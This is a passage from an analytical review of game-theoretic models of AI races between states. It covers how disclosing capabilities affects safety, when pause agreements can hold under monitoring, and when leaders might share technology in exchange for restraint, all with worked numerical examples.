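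The second proposition covers private information, where each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. Stronger states choose more safety because they expect to win even if they go more slowly, while weaker states cut corners on safety to make up for their lower capability. Since a state can't see its rival's capability, its behaviour depends on how its own capability ranks among those its rival might have.

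With public information, each state knows both capabilities. The third proposition shows that there is always exactly one equilibrium in which each state makes a definite choice. That choice now depends on the gap between the two capabilities, so even a very capable state will cut corners on safety if its rival is close behind.

According to the fourth proposition, greater decisiveness always increases the risk of disaster under the first two conditions, unless the risk is zero. When information is public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that a race with extremely high decisiveness is riskier than one with almost none. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once decisiveness (m) passes about 20.

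The fifth proposition shows that states that know neither side's capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether it needs to gamble. The proposition also shows that whether public information is safer than private information depends on decisiveness. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

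A decisiveness of 6 is fairly extreme. If two states were equally capable and one gave up all its safety while the other gave up none, the reckless state would win 99.8% of the time. In this example, sharing information reduces danger unless recklessness almost guarantees victory over a careful, equally capable rival. The crossover would come at a different value of m if enmity or μ changed, so 6 is not a threshold for real races.

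The safest condition has little practical use because a government can hide its capabilities from a rival but can't easily avoid knowing them itself. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to complete ignorance, because groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A government whose laboratories already run frontier systems knows considerably more, so its practical choice is between private and public information.

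### When the better performer always wins

As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the two-team version of *Racing to the Precipice*. The best strategies are then simple enough to work out by hand.

With public information, the leader's safety is min(1, gap/η), where gap is its lead in capability and η is enmity. The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.45. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05, which makes their performances equal, and the leader wins the tie. The laggard could win by cutting its safety slightly below 0.05, but winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.05 to it, and letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So 0.5 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake.

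With private information, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of min(1, x/(1 + η)), where η is enmity. If enmity is 0.9, a state with a capability of 0.95 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and any state with a capability of 1.9 or above takes every precaution.

Two examples with μ at 3 show that making capabilities public can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If the capabilities are 2.5 and 2.3 and are private, both states consider themselves strong and take every precaution, so there is no risk. If they are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and cuts its safety to 0.22, which makes the risk 78%. When the capabilities are instead 1.0 and 0.1 and are private, the stronger state worries that it may be behind and sets its safety at 0.53, which makes the risk 47%. If they are public, it sees that it is safely ahead and takes every precaution, so there is no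 risk.

These examples show the two opposing effects that Emery-Xu and colleagues identify. Sharing information makes a race safer when it reveals a wide gap and more dangerous when it reveals a narrow one. The overall effect depends on how often each kind of gap occurs and how strongly the states respond.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of states. The percentages are calculated from the strategies above and the formula for states that know nothing. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues' closed-form results for two teams.

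| Enmity | μ | States know nothing | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0% | 5% | 7% |

When enmity is high and μ is 3, making capabilities public raises the risk from 13% to 27%. When enmity is high and μ is 1, it makes almost no difference. The largest benefit in the table comes when enmity is low and μ is 1, where public information reduces the risk from 44% to 19%. Rivals with low enmity don't mind losing much, so they cut corners only when they are almost level. When capabilities are public, they can see that most races aren't that close. When capabilities are private, they can't rule out a close race.

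As μ increases, public information becomes worse relative to private information because races become dangerous under different conditions. With public information, a race is dangerous if the two states' capabilities are close, whether high or low. With private information and no luck, the stronger state always wins, so the race is dangerous only if both states are weak. With μ at 3 and enmity at 0.9 again, the states are close enough for the leader to cut corners in 51% of races with public information. With private information, a race is dangerous if both capabilities are below 1.9, which happens in 40% of races. If μ doubles to 6, the risk of disaster with public information roughly halves, to 14%, while the risk with private information falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, 3%.

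When μ is at least 1 + η, the average risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) with public information and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) with private information. Public information is therefore more dangerous if

μ > [(1 + η)² + η²] / (3η)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print a stricter condition, probably by mistake. It uses the cube of 1 + η, but their strategies imply the square. The corrected condition matters most when enmity is low. At an enmity of 0.2, public information is safer when μ is below about 2.5.

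At an enmity of 0.9, the balance comes at a μ of about 1.44, the value used in the example with the crossover near m = 6. The private formula takes a different form there. The extra danger from public information that appears above m = 6 in that example must therefore shrink to almost nothing as decisiveness becomes extreme, so making a race more decisive does not always make openness worse.

### Why openness helps when luck matters

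Under both information conditions, luck increases the risk by giving weaker and less careful states a better chance of winning. But it also makes cutting corners a less reliable way to win, so states are more careful.

This second effect is strong with public information. A small change in performance affects the outcome most when two states are level, and here they know that they are. If decisiveness falls, speed gives them less of an advantage, and they quickly become more careful. In the formula for a level race, halving m doubles the safety level until both states reach full safety.

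States with private information respond more slowly. Each must allow for a rival that is far ahead or far behind, in which case a small change in performance hardly matters. A weak state also keeps cutting corners on safety because it doesn't know whether it has fallen behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the contrast by holding one state's capability at 0.5, with μ at 1, and varying the other's. With public information, the race is most dangerous when both capabilities are at 0.5, but safety there also recovers quickly as decisiveness falls. With private information, the winner's expected safety changes much less.

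They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development and that secrecy is safer near the end. Two governments would find this difficult to put into practice. If they disclose their capabilities early on, each will learn how the other works and how fast it tends to improve, and they will still know this when the race becomes decisive, even if they have stopped exchanging new results. A government may also be unable to tell when the late phase has begun.

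### Enmity and the hostile laggard

In every condition, greater enmity either reduces the safety that states choose or leaves it unchanged. It also makes the other dangers worse, and in highly decisive races even fairly low enmity can bring the risk close to its maximum. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity: states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would be disastrous for a state's security. The United States would worry less if Britain built a new weapon than if an enemy did, but even enemies are unlikely to risk a catastrophe to gain a slightly better fighter jet.

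Beliefs about intentions therefore affect the race as well as the bargaining. A state that thinks its rival would use a victory to dominate it will act as though enmity is high, even if the rival has no such plan. In a level race with m at 6, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the safety each state chooses from 0.37 to 0.67. Some of the costly signals of restraint in *Demonstrating Restraint* might raise safety in this way even if they never led to a treaty.

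Narrowing the gap between rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that know each other's capability and can deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to control it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard refrains from using the technology unless it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

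The difference probably comes from timing. In the model with decisiveness, each state chooses once, and a leader that is far enough ahead can win while taking every precaution. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a state can move early, so a laggard can gamble on an unsafe version before the leader has made its own safe. A bitter rival that is somewhat behind has the most reason to do this, since one that is very far behind has little chance of winning even if it gambles.

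Both states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* already know the size of the gap, so the model does not directly test what happens when they discover it. If the result carries over, telling a hostile and fairly capable rival that it has fallen behind could lead it to take the risk that the disclosure was meant to prevent. A government deciding what to reveal would need to judge how hostile its rival is as well as how far behind.

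Sharing safety research can also have drawbacks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce the overall risk less than expected and can even increase it, because states may start to use technologies they had thought too dangerous.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft with a separate model, finds that a team with a large enough lead may be able to adopt the level of safety that would be best for society and still win. It also finds that greater trust between teams improves the outcome. The draft supports the idea that a wide gap calms a race, but it doesn't remove the problem of a hostile laggard that can deploy first.

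### Errors that do not cancel out

States in these models can be wrong about each other, but only in a limited way, because even with private information they know the true range of capabilities and that every value in it is equally likely. A weak state facing another weak one will overestimate its rival, and a strong state facing another strong one will underestimate it. Over many races these errors cancel out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager write in a forum summary that openness stops states from mistakenly believing they are behind. In these models, that mistake results from the random draw of capabilities.

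Governments can also be biased, for example if officials consistently exaggerate a rival's progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not analyse this case, but their strategies for a very decisive race can illustrate what effect such bias might have. Suppose the true gap is 0.45, enmity is 0.9 and both states know the gap. The leader chooses a safety of 0.5 and wins, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

Suppose instead that both believe the gap is 0.36. The leader lowers its safety to 0.4 and still wins, with a 60% risk of disaster. If both believe the gap is 0.72, the leader feels secure and raises its safety to 0.8, while the laggard chooses 0.08. But the laggard is closer than either realises, so it wins, and its low safety puts the risk of disaster at 92%.

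Both errors are harmful, but in this example the one that makes the leader more careful is much worse, because it lets a reckless rival win. This result requires that luck play almost no role in the race and that both states share the same false belief. With more luck, a small error would change the winner only some of the time. Still, the example shows that encouraging a government to believe it has a comfortable lead is not a safe way to slow a race. It also shows a benefit of inspections that the model with correct average beliefs can't measure.

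States can also misjudge decisiveness. Suppose two evenly matched rivals both think decisiveness, m, is 10 when it is 3. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose a safety of 0.22 instead of the 0.74 they would choose with correct beliefs. Neither gains an advantage, and the risk of disaster rises from 26% to 78%. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress could increase risk for this reason. They also suggest studying states that know different things about decisiveness. A state that thinks the race is mostly luck might still cut corners on safety if it expects its rival to treat every small lead as vital.

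Finally, the models assume that each state's capability is independent of its rival's. In AI, the follower may learn from the leader's published work or copy its systems, as in Gan's scenarios. This would tend to keep their capabilities closer than if they were independent. Narrow gaps would be more common, so public information would increase the danger more often than the table suggests.

### More rivals, repeated choices and the option to stop

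The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues has only two states, while Armstrong and colleagues allow for more. In their formulas, with μ at 3, enmity at 0.9 and no luck, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 0% to 33% with no information, from 13% to 46% with private information, and from 27% to 51% with public information. With more teams, someone is more likely to be close behind the leader.

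With private information, adding teams can also make a race safer if capability matters enough. The strongest team wins, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be so weak that it needs to take risks. Adding teams has no such benefit when information is public. An exchange between two governments would also be harder to assess if a third were racing, since the two could learn that they are far apart and still not know how close the third is.

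In the basic model only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner uses the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption to cover races in which both sides run dangerous tests along the way. Each state then bears part of the risk that the other creates and gets less benefit from its own precautions, so both take fewer. If both states' choices count equally, μ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and decisiveness is extreme, their formula for states that know nothing gives a risk of 56%, compared with 20% when only the winner's safety matters. In their simulations, relaxing the assumption also raises the risk when states have public or private information.

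States may also disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more about avoiding one than autocracies do. A state that cares more about disaster is safer in general, but it chooses less safety against a reckless rival than against one that shares its concern. The same reasoning would apply to any two governments that disagreed about the danger. If one persuaded the other that the danger was serious, both might slow down, even if neither learned anything new about their relative capability.

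The states in the model choose their level of safety only once, whereas a real race unfolds over years. Repeated choices could make disclosure safer, because a state that learns its rival is slowing down can slow down too. They could also make disclosure more dangerous, because a laggard can learn from each new result that it is close enough to catch up. The states in the model also cannot leave the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and that a model in which states choose how much to spend might explain why. If a laggard can drop out, discovering a wide gap could end the race.

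The states also cannot decide what to reveal, as they can in the models of strategic ambiguity, because information is either public or private from the start. A real government could publicise its best results to discourage a distant rival and hide them from a close one. The comparison between public and private information would then not describe the choice either government faced.

The lack of a treaty option in these race models is the limitation that could change their conclusions most. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries with the same information and the same view of the risks. Each chooses between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating. If the benefit of being first is greater than the perceived danger, both are likely to accelerate. If the danger seems greater, they may still accelerate,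 but cooperation becomes more stable. Two countries can therefore fully understand each other's position and still be stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave.

An agreement could be especially valuable to close rivals, for whom disclosure alone is most dangerous. Suppose again that enmity is 0.9, there is no luck and both states know that the gap is 0.2. Without an agreement, the leader's safety is 0.22, and the race is worth 0.22 to the leader and 0.022 to the laggard. If both could commit to full safety, the leader would still win, but the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.1 to the laggard. Both payoffs would be about four and a half times as large, and disclosing their capabilities could help the states see this. The laggard would then have a strong reason to cheat, since it could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and receive almost 0.8 instead of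 0.1. Full safety would last only if the leader could detect the cheating in time to respond, or if the laggard expected to lose more than it gained by cheating.

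## Models of a pause: when an agreement between rivals can hold

Researchers use models of a pause to study when rivals could keep an agreement despite the temptation to cheat. In the simplest models, each of two states either pauses or races, and the result depends on how the modeller thinks each state ranks the outcomes.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated dealings and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated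 dealings, which usually help rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue unintended goals.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rivals deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each state likes a mutual pause best and races only if it expects its rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would instead do best by racing while its rival pauses. In their example, a mutual pause is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

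Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so pausing is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If a mutual pause were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would pause. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect when both states would gain a great deal from a mutual pause.

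Their ranking rests on the argument that the reason governments would race is also a reason not to. Governments would race because they expect superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But a technology that could defeat a nuclear power would be catastrophic if its developer lost control of it. It would also give a few people enormous power over their own country and give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also looks for an alternative to threats of preventive war, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

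According to Katzke and Futerman, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't know about the project, or think they can win. In each case the rival avoids war because it is ignorant or optimistic, so accurate information could make war more likely.

A government could accept that the winner takes everything and still think that its own engineers would keep control of the AI. It would then prefer racing alone to a mutual pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma. One such government is enough to prevent a pause, because it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival that expects this will race too. Governments also can't observe each other's preferences, so two that both prefer a mutual pause may suspect each other of wanting to win.

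Katzke and Futerman illustrate how such suspicion works. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, it will build superintelligence. If it came to believe that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, it would hold back, even though its view of the technology had not changed.

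### When uncertainty favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either game. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, while a state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins.

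A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The leader is ahead by Δ, and σ measures what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Let P be a state's chance of winning if both pause. If its rival pauses, the state will also pause when

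C ≥ W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P)/0.15 − 1

A state that is unlikely to win gains more by speeding up, so the laggard must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. Roussel and colleagues derive a second threshold for pausing, which applies when the rival races. The table applies both thresholds to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1).

| σ | Leader's advantage | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
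|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | C below 1.59 | never | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | C below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | never | above 3.56 |
| 0.2 | none | C below 0.76 | never | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | C below 0.70 | 0.70 to 1.57 | never | above 1.57 |

Suppose that σ is 0.1 and that catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. Two equally advanced states are then in a trust dilemma, in which they can sustain a pause if each expects the other to keep it. If one state is 0.2 ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A laggard that wrongly believed it was level with the leader would be willing to pause, but not once it learned the truth.

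Doubling σ makes pausing rational at a much lower cost of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues take this to mean that states are more willing to pause when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their model, so σ can't represent the possibility that nobody succeeds. It acts like luck in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where a σ of 0.1 would correspond to a decisiveness of 10. The model therefore shows that states are more willing to pause when racing is a less reliable way to win. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible might have a similar effect by making the prize less likely, but the model does not test this.

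Pausing in this model also differs from an agreed halt, because two states that both pause keep developing superintelligence safely, and the leader usually wins. The laggard gives up its best chance of catching up and gets nothing in return, so a wide gap makes it less willing to pause. It would give up less under an agreement that froze both programmes.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show that any government rates the harm highly enough to cross one of these thresholds. They leave uncertainty about the size of the gap for future work, but expect that this uncertainty would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

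### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan's model centres on how long a state has to react to cheating, which the models above do not measure. In it, a follower closes the gap G with a leader in two ways. Its own research narrows the gap at a speed of a per month. It also learns from the leader's published or leaked advances, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δG.

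In the simplest version, where a does not change, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. For example, if the follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up, about 80% of its progress at the start comes from diffusion.

Gan's full scenario is an illustration, not an estimate. It uses the same lag and catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project. The follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which accounts for 81% of its early progress. The leader could match the follower's own research with 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

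Now suppose both states agree to stop advancing capabilities but continue safety research. The gap stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The later a follower breaks the agreement, the more computing power it has and the sooner it catches up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months by month 24.

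The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If a breakout began at the start of the pause, a leader that took ten months to detect it could still respond in time. If the breakout began in month 12, the follower would catch up in 8.61 months, before the leader detected it.

### What the two sides will pay for monitoring

A long response window doesn't guarantee that the follower will comply. Gan therefore adds a game in which the two governments first decide whether to pay for monitoring, and then choose whether to keep the pause or secretly break it. The illustrative payoffs have the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma:

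- 2.5 to each state if both pause
- 3.2 to a state that breaks out without a response
- 1.0 to each state if both race
- 0.6 to a state that waits while its rival advances

Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect an ongoing breakout, and w the response window in months. The chance of detecting the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If the other state detects it in time, it restarts its own programme and both states race, which is worth 1.0 to each. The threat to restart is believable because waiting would be worth only 0.6 to that state.

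A breakout therefore yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is caught in time, and monitoring must keep its expected payoff at or below the 2.5 from complying. This requires m to be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). For a 12-month window, the minimum m is 0.0319. Monitoring at that level has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, but that is enough to remove the expected gain from cheating.

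Gan's condition for cooperation is that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout leaves neither side worse off than it would be without cooperation. In this example, each state gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a mutual race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m, so neither will agree to an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The condition therefore fails once the response window is shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

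| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Cooperation supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | no |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would be so burdensome that both states would rather race. Even before then, both could still end up racing, because each will race if it expects the other to.

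Changing one assumption at a time can move this date a long way.

| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| both do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| the leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
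| the leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| the follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer, so each state has more to lose by breaking it and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The calculation stops at 31.8 months because the rest of the planned 36-month pause is then too short for a breakout to succeed.

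A follower with the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in Gan's main scenario. Neither state would pay for that much monitoring at the original cost, but a pause could begin if monitoring cost half as much. The main scenario may therefore overstate the prospects for a pause between two countries that both have strong research programmes of their own.

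Gan also models two equally capable countries. Either would move ahead as soon as it broke out, so Gan considers different thresholds for a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

Gan assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe when one state advances alone. If a government put that risk above 34% and no other payoffs changed, it would rather keep a mutual pause than get away with a breakout, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. The government would then need monitoring only for reassurance that its rival was pausing too.

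However, more fear of catastrophe does not always help an agreement hold. Gan repeats the calculation with the higher risks in the scenario itself, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would then rather wait than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but the states gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. In Roussel and colleagues' model, greater fear of catastrophe always favours pausing, because no state has to threaten to race to enforce the pause.

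Some of Gan's assumptions are open to challenge. The model's values for how much the two governments care about survival and control are not based on evidence. Its monitoring cost leaves out the security risk of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. The model also treats the follower passing the paused leader as decisive. But if the follower broke out at the start of the 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end to restart, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In this scenario, the breakout would matter only if the follower could do something valuable with a temporary lead.

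### Plan A as a bargain

Gan presents the result as a test for Plan A, which has an agreement in 2029 and a pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side would let inspectors count its chips and would make its research transparent. In return, neither would have to fear that the other was using the pause to win.

Signing six years before the pause might make the bargaining easier, because neither side could be sure who would be ahead in 2035. But once 2035 arrived, the side that was ahead would have a reason to delay or demand better terms, so signing early would not solve the commitment problem.

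Plan A's pause would last sixty months, far longer than cooperation can hold in any of the examples above. Those examples assume a shorter pause, so they don't prove that Plan A would fail, but they do suggest that it would need much cheaper monitoring or some way to stop the response window from shrinking. In Gan's model, only growth in computing power shrinks the window, so freezing each side's stock of chips would keep it constant. Gan takes that growth as given and does not examine a freeze.

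Transparency could also work against the pause. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Research transparency that increased diffusion would shorten the catch-up time. The leader would have to prove that it was complying without teaching the follower how to catch up.

### If a government misjudges the gap

Gan assumes that both governments know the gap, and says that uncertainty about capabilities would require a more complex model. The following catch-up times are an inference from Gan's equations, not a result in the paper. They assume that the follower has half of the leader's computing power and learns nothing from the leader. A follower that is six months behind when a pause starts catches up in 6.0 months, and one that is nine months behind catches up in 7.8 months. The payoffs and the monitoring cost are the same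 in both cases.

Suppose that the follower is six months behind and knows it, but the leader believes that the gap is nine months.

1. The leader expects a response window of 7.8 months, which is longer than the critical window of 6.89, so it thinks a pause can work.
2. It proposes the cheapest monitoring that would deter a breakout with that window, an m of 0.0488.
3. The true window is only 6.0 months, so this monitoring has a 25% chance of catching a breakout in time.
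4. For the follower, breaking out is worth 2.64 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying.
5. The follower signs, pays its share of the monitoring and cheats.

In this case the leader's overconfidence makes an agreement possible and causes it to fail. The follower has no reason to correct the mistake, and the leader can learn nothing about the true gap from the follower's willingness to sign.

Now suppose the gap is nine months but the leader believes it is six. The leader expects a window of 6.0 months and concludes that no affordable monitoring would work. It refuses a pause that would have been worth 1.18 to each side after monitoring costs, and each side gets 1.0 from racing instead. If the leader believes the gap is eight months, it signs but insists on more monitoring than it needs, which lowers each side's payoff to 1.08.

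The follower's beliefs also matter, because it has to judge whether a breakout would succeed. A follower that overestimates the gap will expect a breakout to take longer, and may comply even when monitoring is too weak to deter it otherwise. A follower that underestimates the gap may break an agreement that should have deterred it. The safest errors are therefore for the leader to slightly underestimate the gap and the follower to overestimate it. If the leader underestimates it by too much, there is no agreement.

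Misjudging the follower's speed can be more dangerous than misjudging its distance. Suppose the leader gets the six-month gap right but underestimates the follower's computing power, and so expects it to catch up in 12 months instead of 4.4. Monitoring designed for the longer catch-up time would have a 13% chance of catching a breakout in time, and breaking out would be worth 2.91 to the follower. An accurate count of the follower's chips could prevent this mistake even if the leader learned nothing new about the follower's best models.

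### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The follower in a race may want more than a rival's promise to stop. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines when a follower would drop out in exchange for the leader's technology.

In each period, a state can pay for research that may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be transformative AI, which ends the race in favour of whoever made it. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race starts again.

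The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. Both face fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only technology it has already tested.

In one of the paper's examples, the bargain works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to race because its chance of winning is too good to give up. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its technology. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

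The effect appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that a distant laggard would keep researching without a deal, but not so valuable that the leader would lose too much by sharing them. If ordinary advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal, so a very wide gap can prevent a race. If they are worth too much, the bargain is impossible whatever the size of the gap.

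High stakes can make this bargain easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the loss is only 1, the laggard is willing to stop at any gap, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share its technology, so there is no bargain.

This example assumes that both states know the gap, so the effect of a mistake is again an inference. Suppose the true gap is two, but the laggard thinks it is one and the leader thinks it is three. Each overrates its own position and neither accepts the bargain, so correcting only one state's belief would not produce an agreement. But if the true gap is three and both think it is two, they will accept a bargain that the leader would abandon after learning the truth.

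An agreement can hold without perfect monitoring because cheating has drawbacks even when nobody detects it. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It has to pay for the research, risks an accident that would expose it, and can't openly use its discoveries without revealing what it has done. It would receive the leader's older discoveries even without the secret research. When transformative AI is probably far away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by complying.

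They also consider a laggard that can't see what the leader has discovered. The leader then shares one discovery at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that each one arrives. This can work for some parameter values, but it may end if the leader makes no progress for so long that the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell whether its rival has been unlucky or has broken the agreement. In each version of the model, only one state is unable to see the other's research, so neither version shows that the agreement would hold if both states were hiding their research.

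Paying the laggard money is often less reliable than sharing technology. If the laggard stops researching and receives only money, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and will resume racing before the last payment. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying even earlier, and the agreement unravels backward from the last payment. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to punish the leader by racing again. Money still works for some parameter values in the model, including a few where sharing technology does not.

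The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has some features of this bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union left this promise out of their first draft. They began revising the draft in 1967 after other countries objected, including some that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. Stafford and Trager see those countries as close enough to a bomb to be a threat but far enough from one to accept a deal.

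The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, disputes this reading of the treaty, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons. Some research also finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Sharing AI technology could have the same drawback if it helped the laggard do the research it had promised to stop.

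The two models also differ in the gap they require between the rivals. In Gan's model, the leader needs a follower that would take a long time to catch up, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model, the follower must be able to rejoin the race quickly enough to deter the leader from breaking its promise. Sharing technology can make the leader's promise more credible, but it also leaves the leader less time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement.

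### What states want at entry and at exit

States deciding whether to sign must also consider how the agreement will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines this for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model and raises the cap when conditions are met. It compares conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much control each state keeps over its own decisions, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

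The condition for ending a pause should be easy to verify and should track whether AI has become safe, but these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is weak evidence of safety. A requirement for progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but the parties may disagree about whether they have met it.

The paper suggests that what states want when they enter a pause depends on the gap between the leader and its rival. If the leader cares most about reducing the danger, a larger gap allows the parties to choose a more accurate exit condition, even if it is harder to verify and has less precedent. The paper does not explain why, but a leader with a large advantage presumably has time to wait while experts argue over whether the condition has been met. A leader that thinks its rival is close behind would have more reason to insist on a clear date or an easy way out.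 A false belief about the gap could therefore lead to the wrong exit terms even if it did not prevent the agreement.

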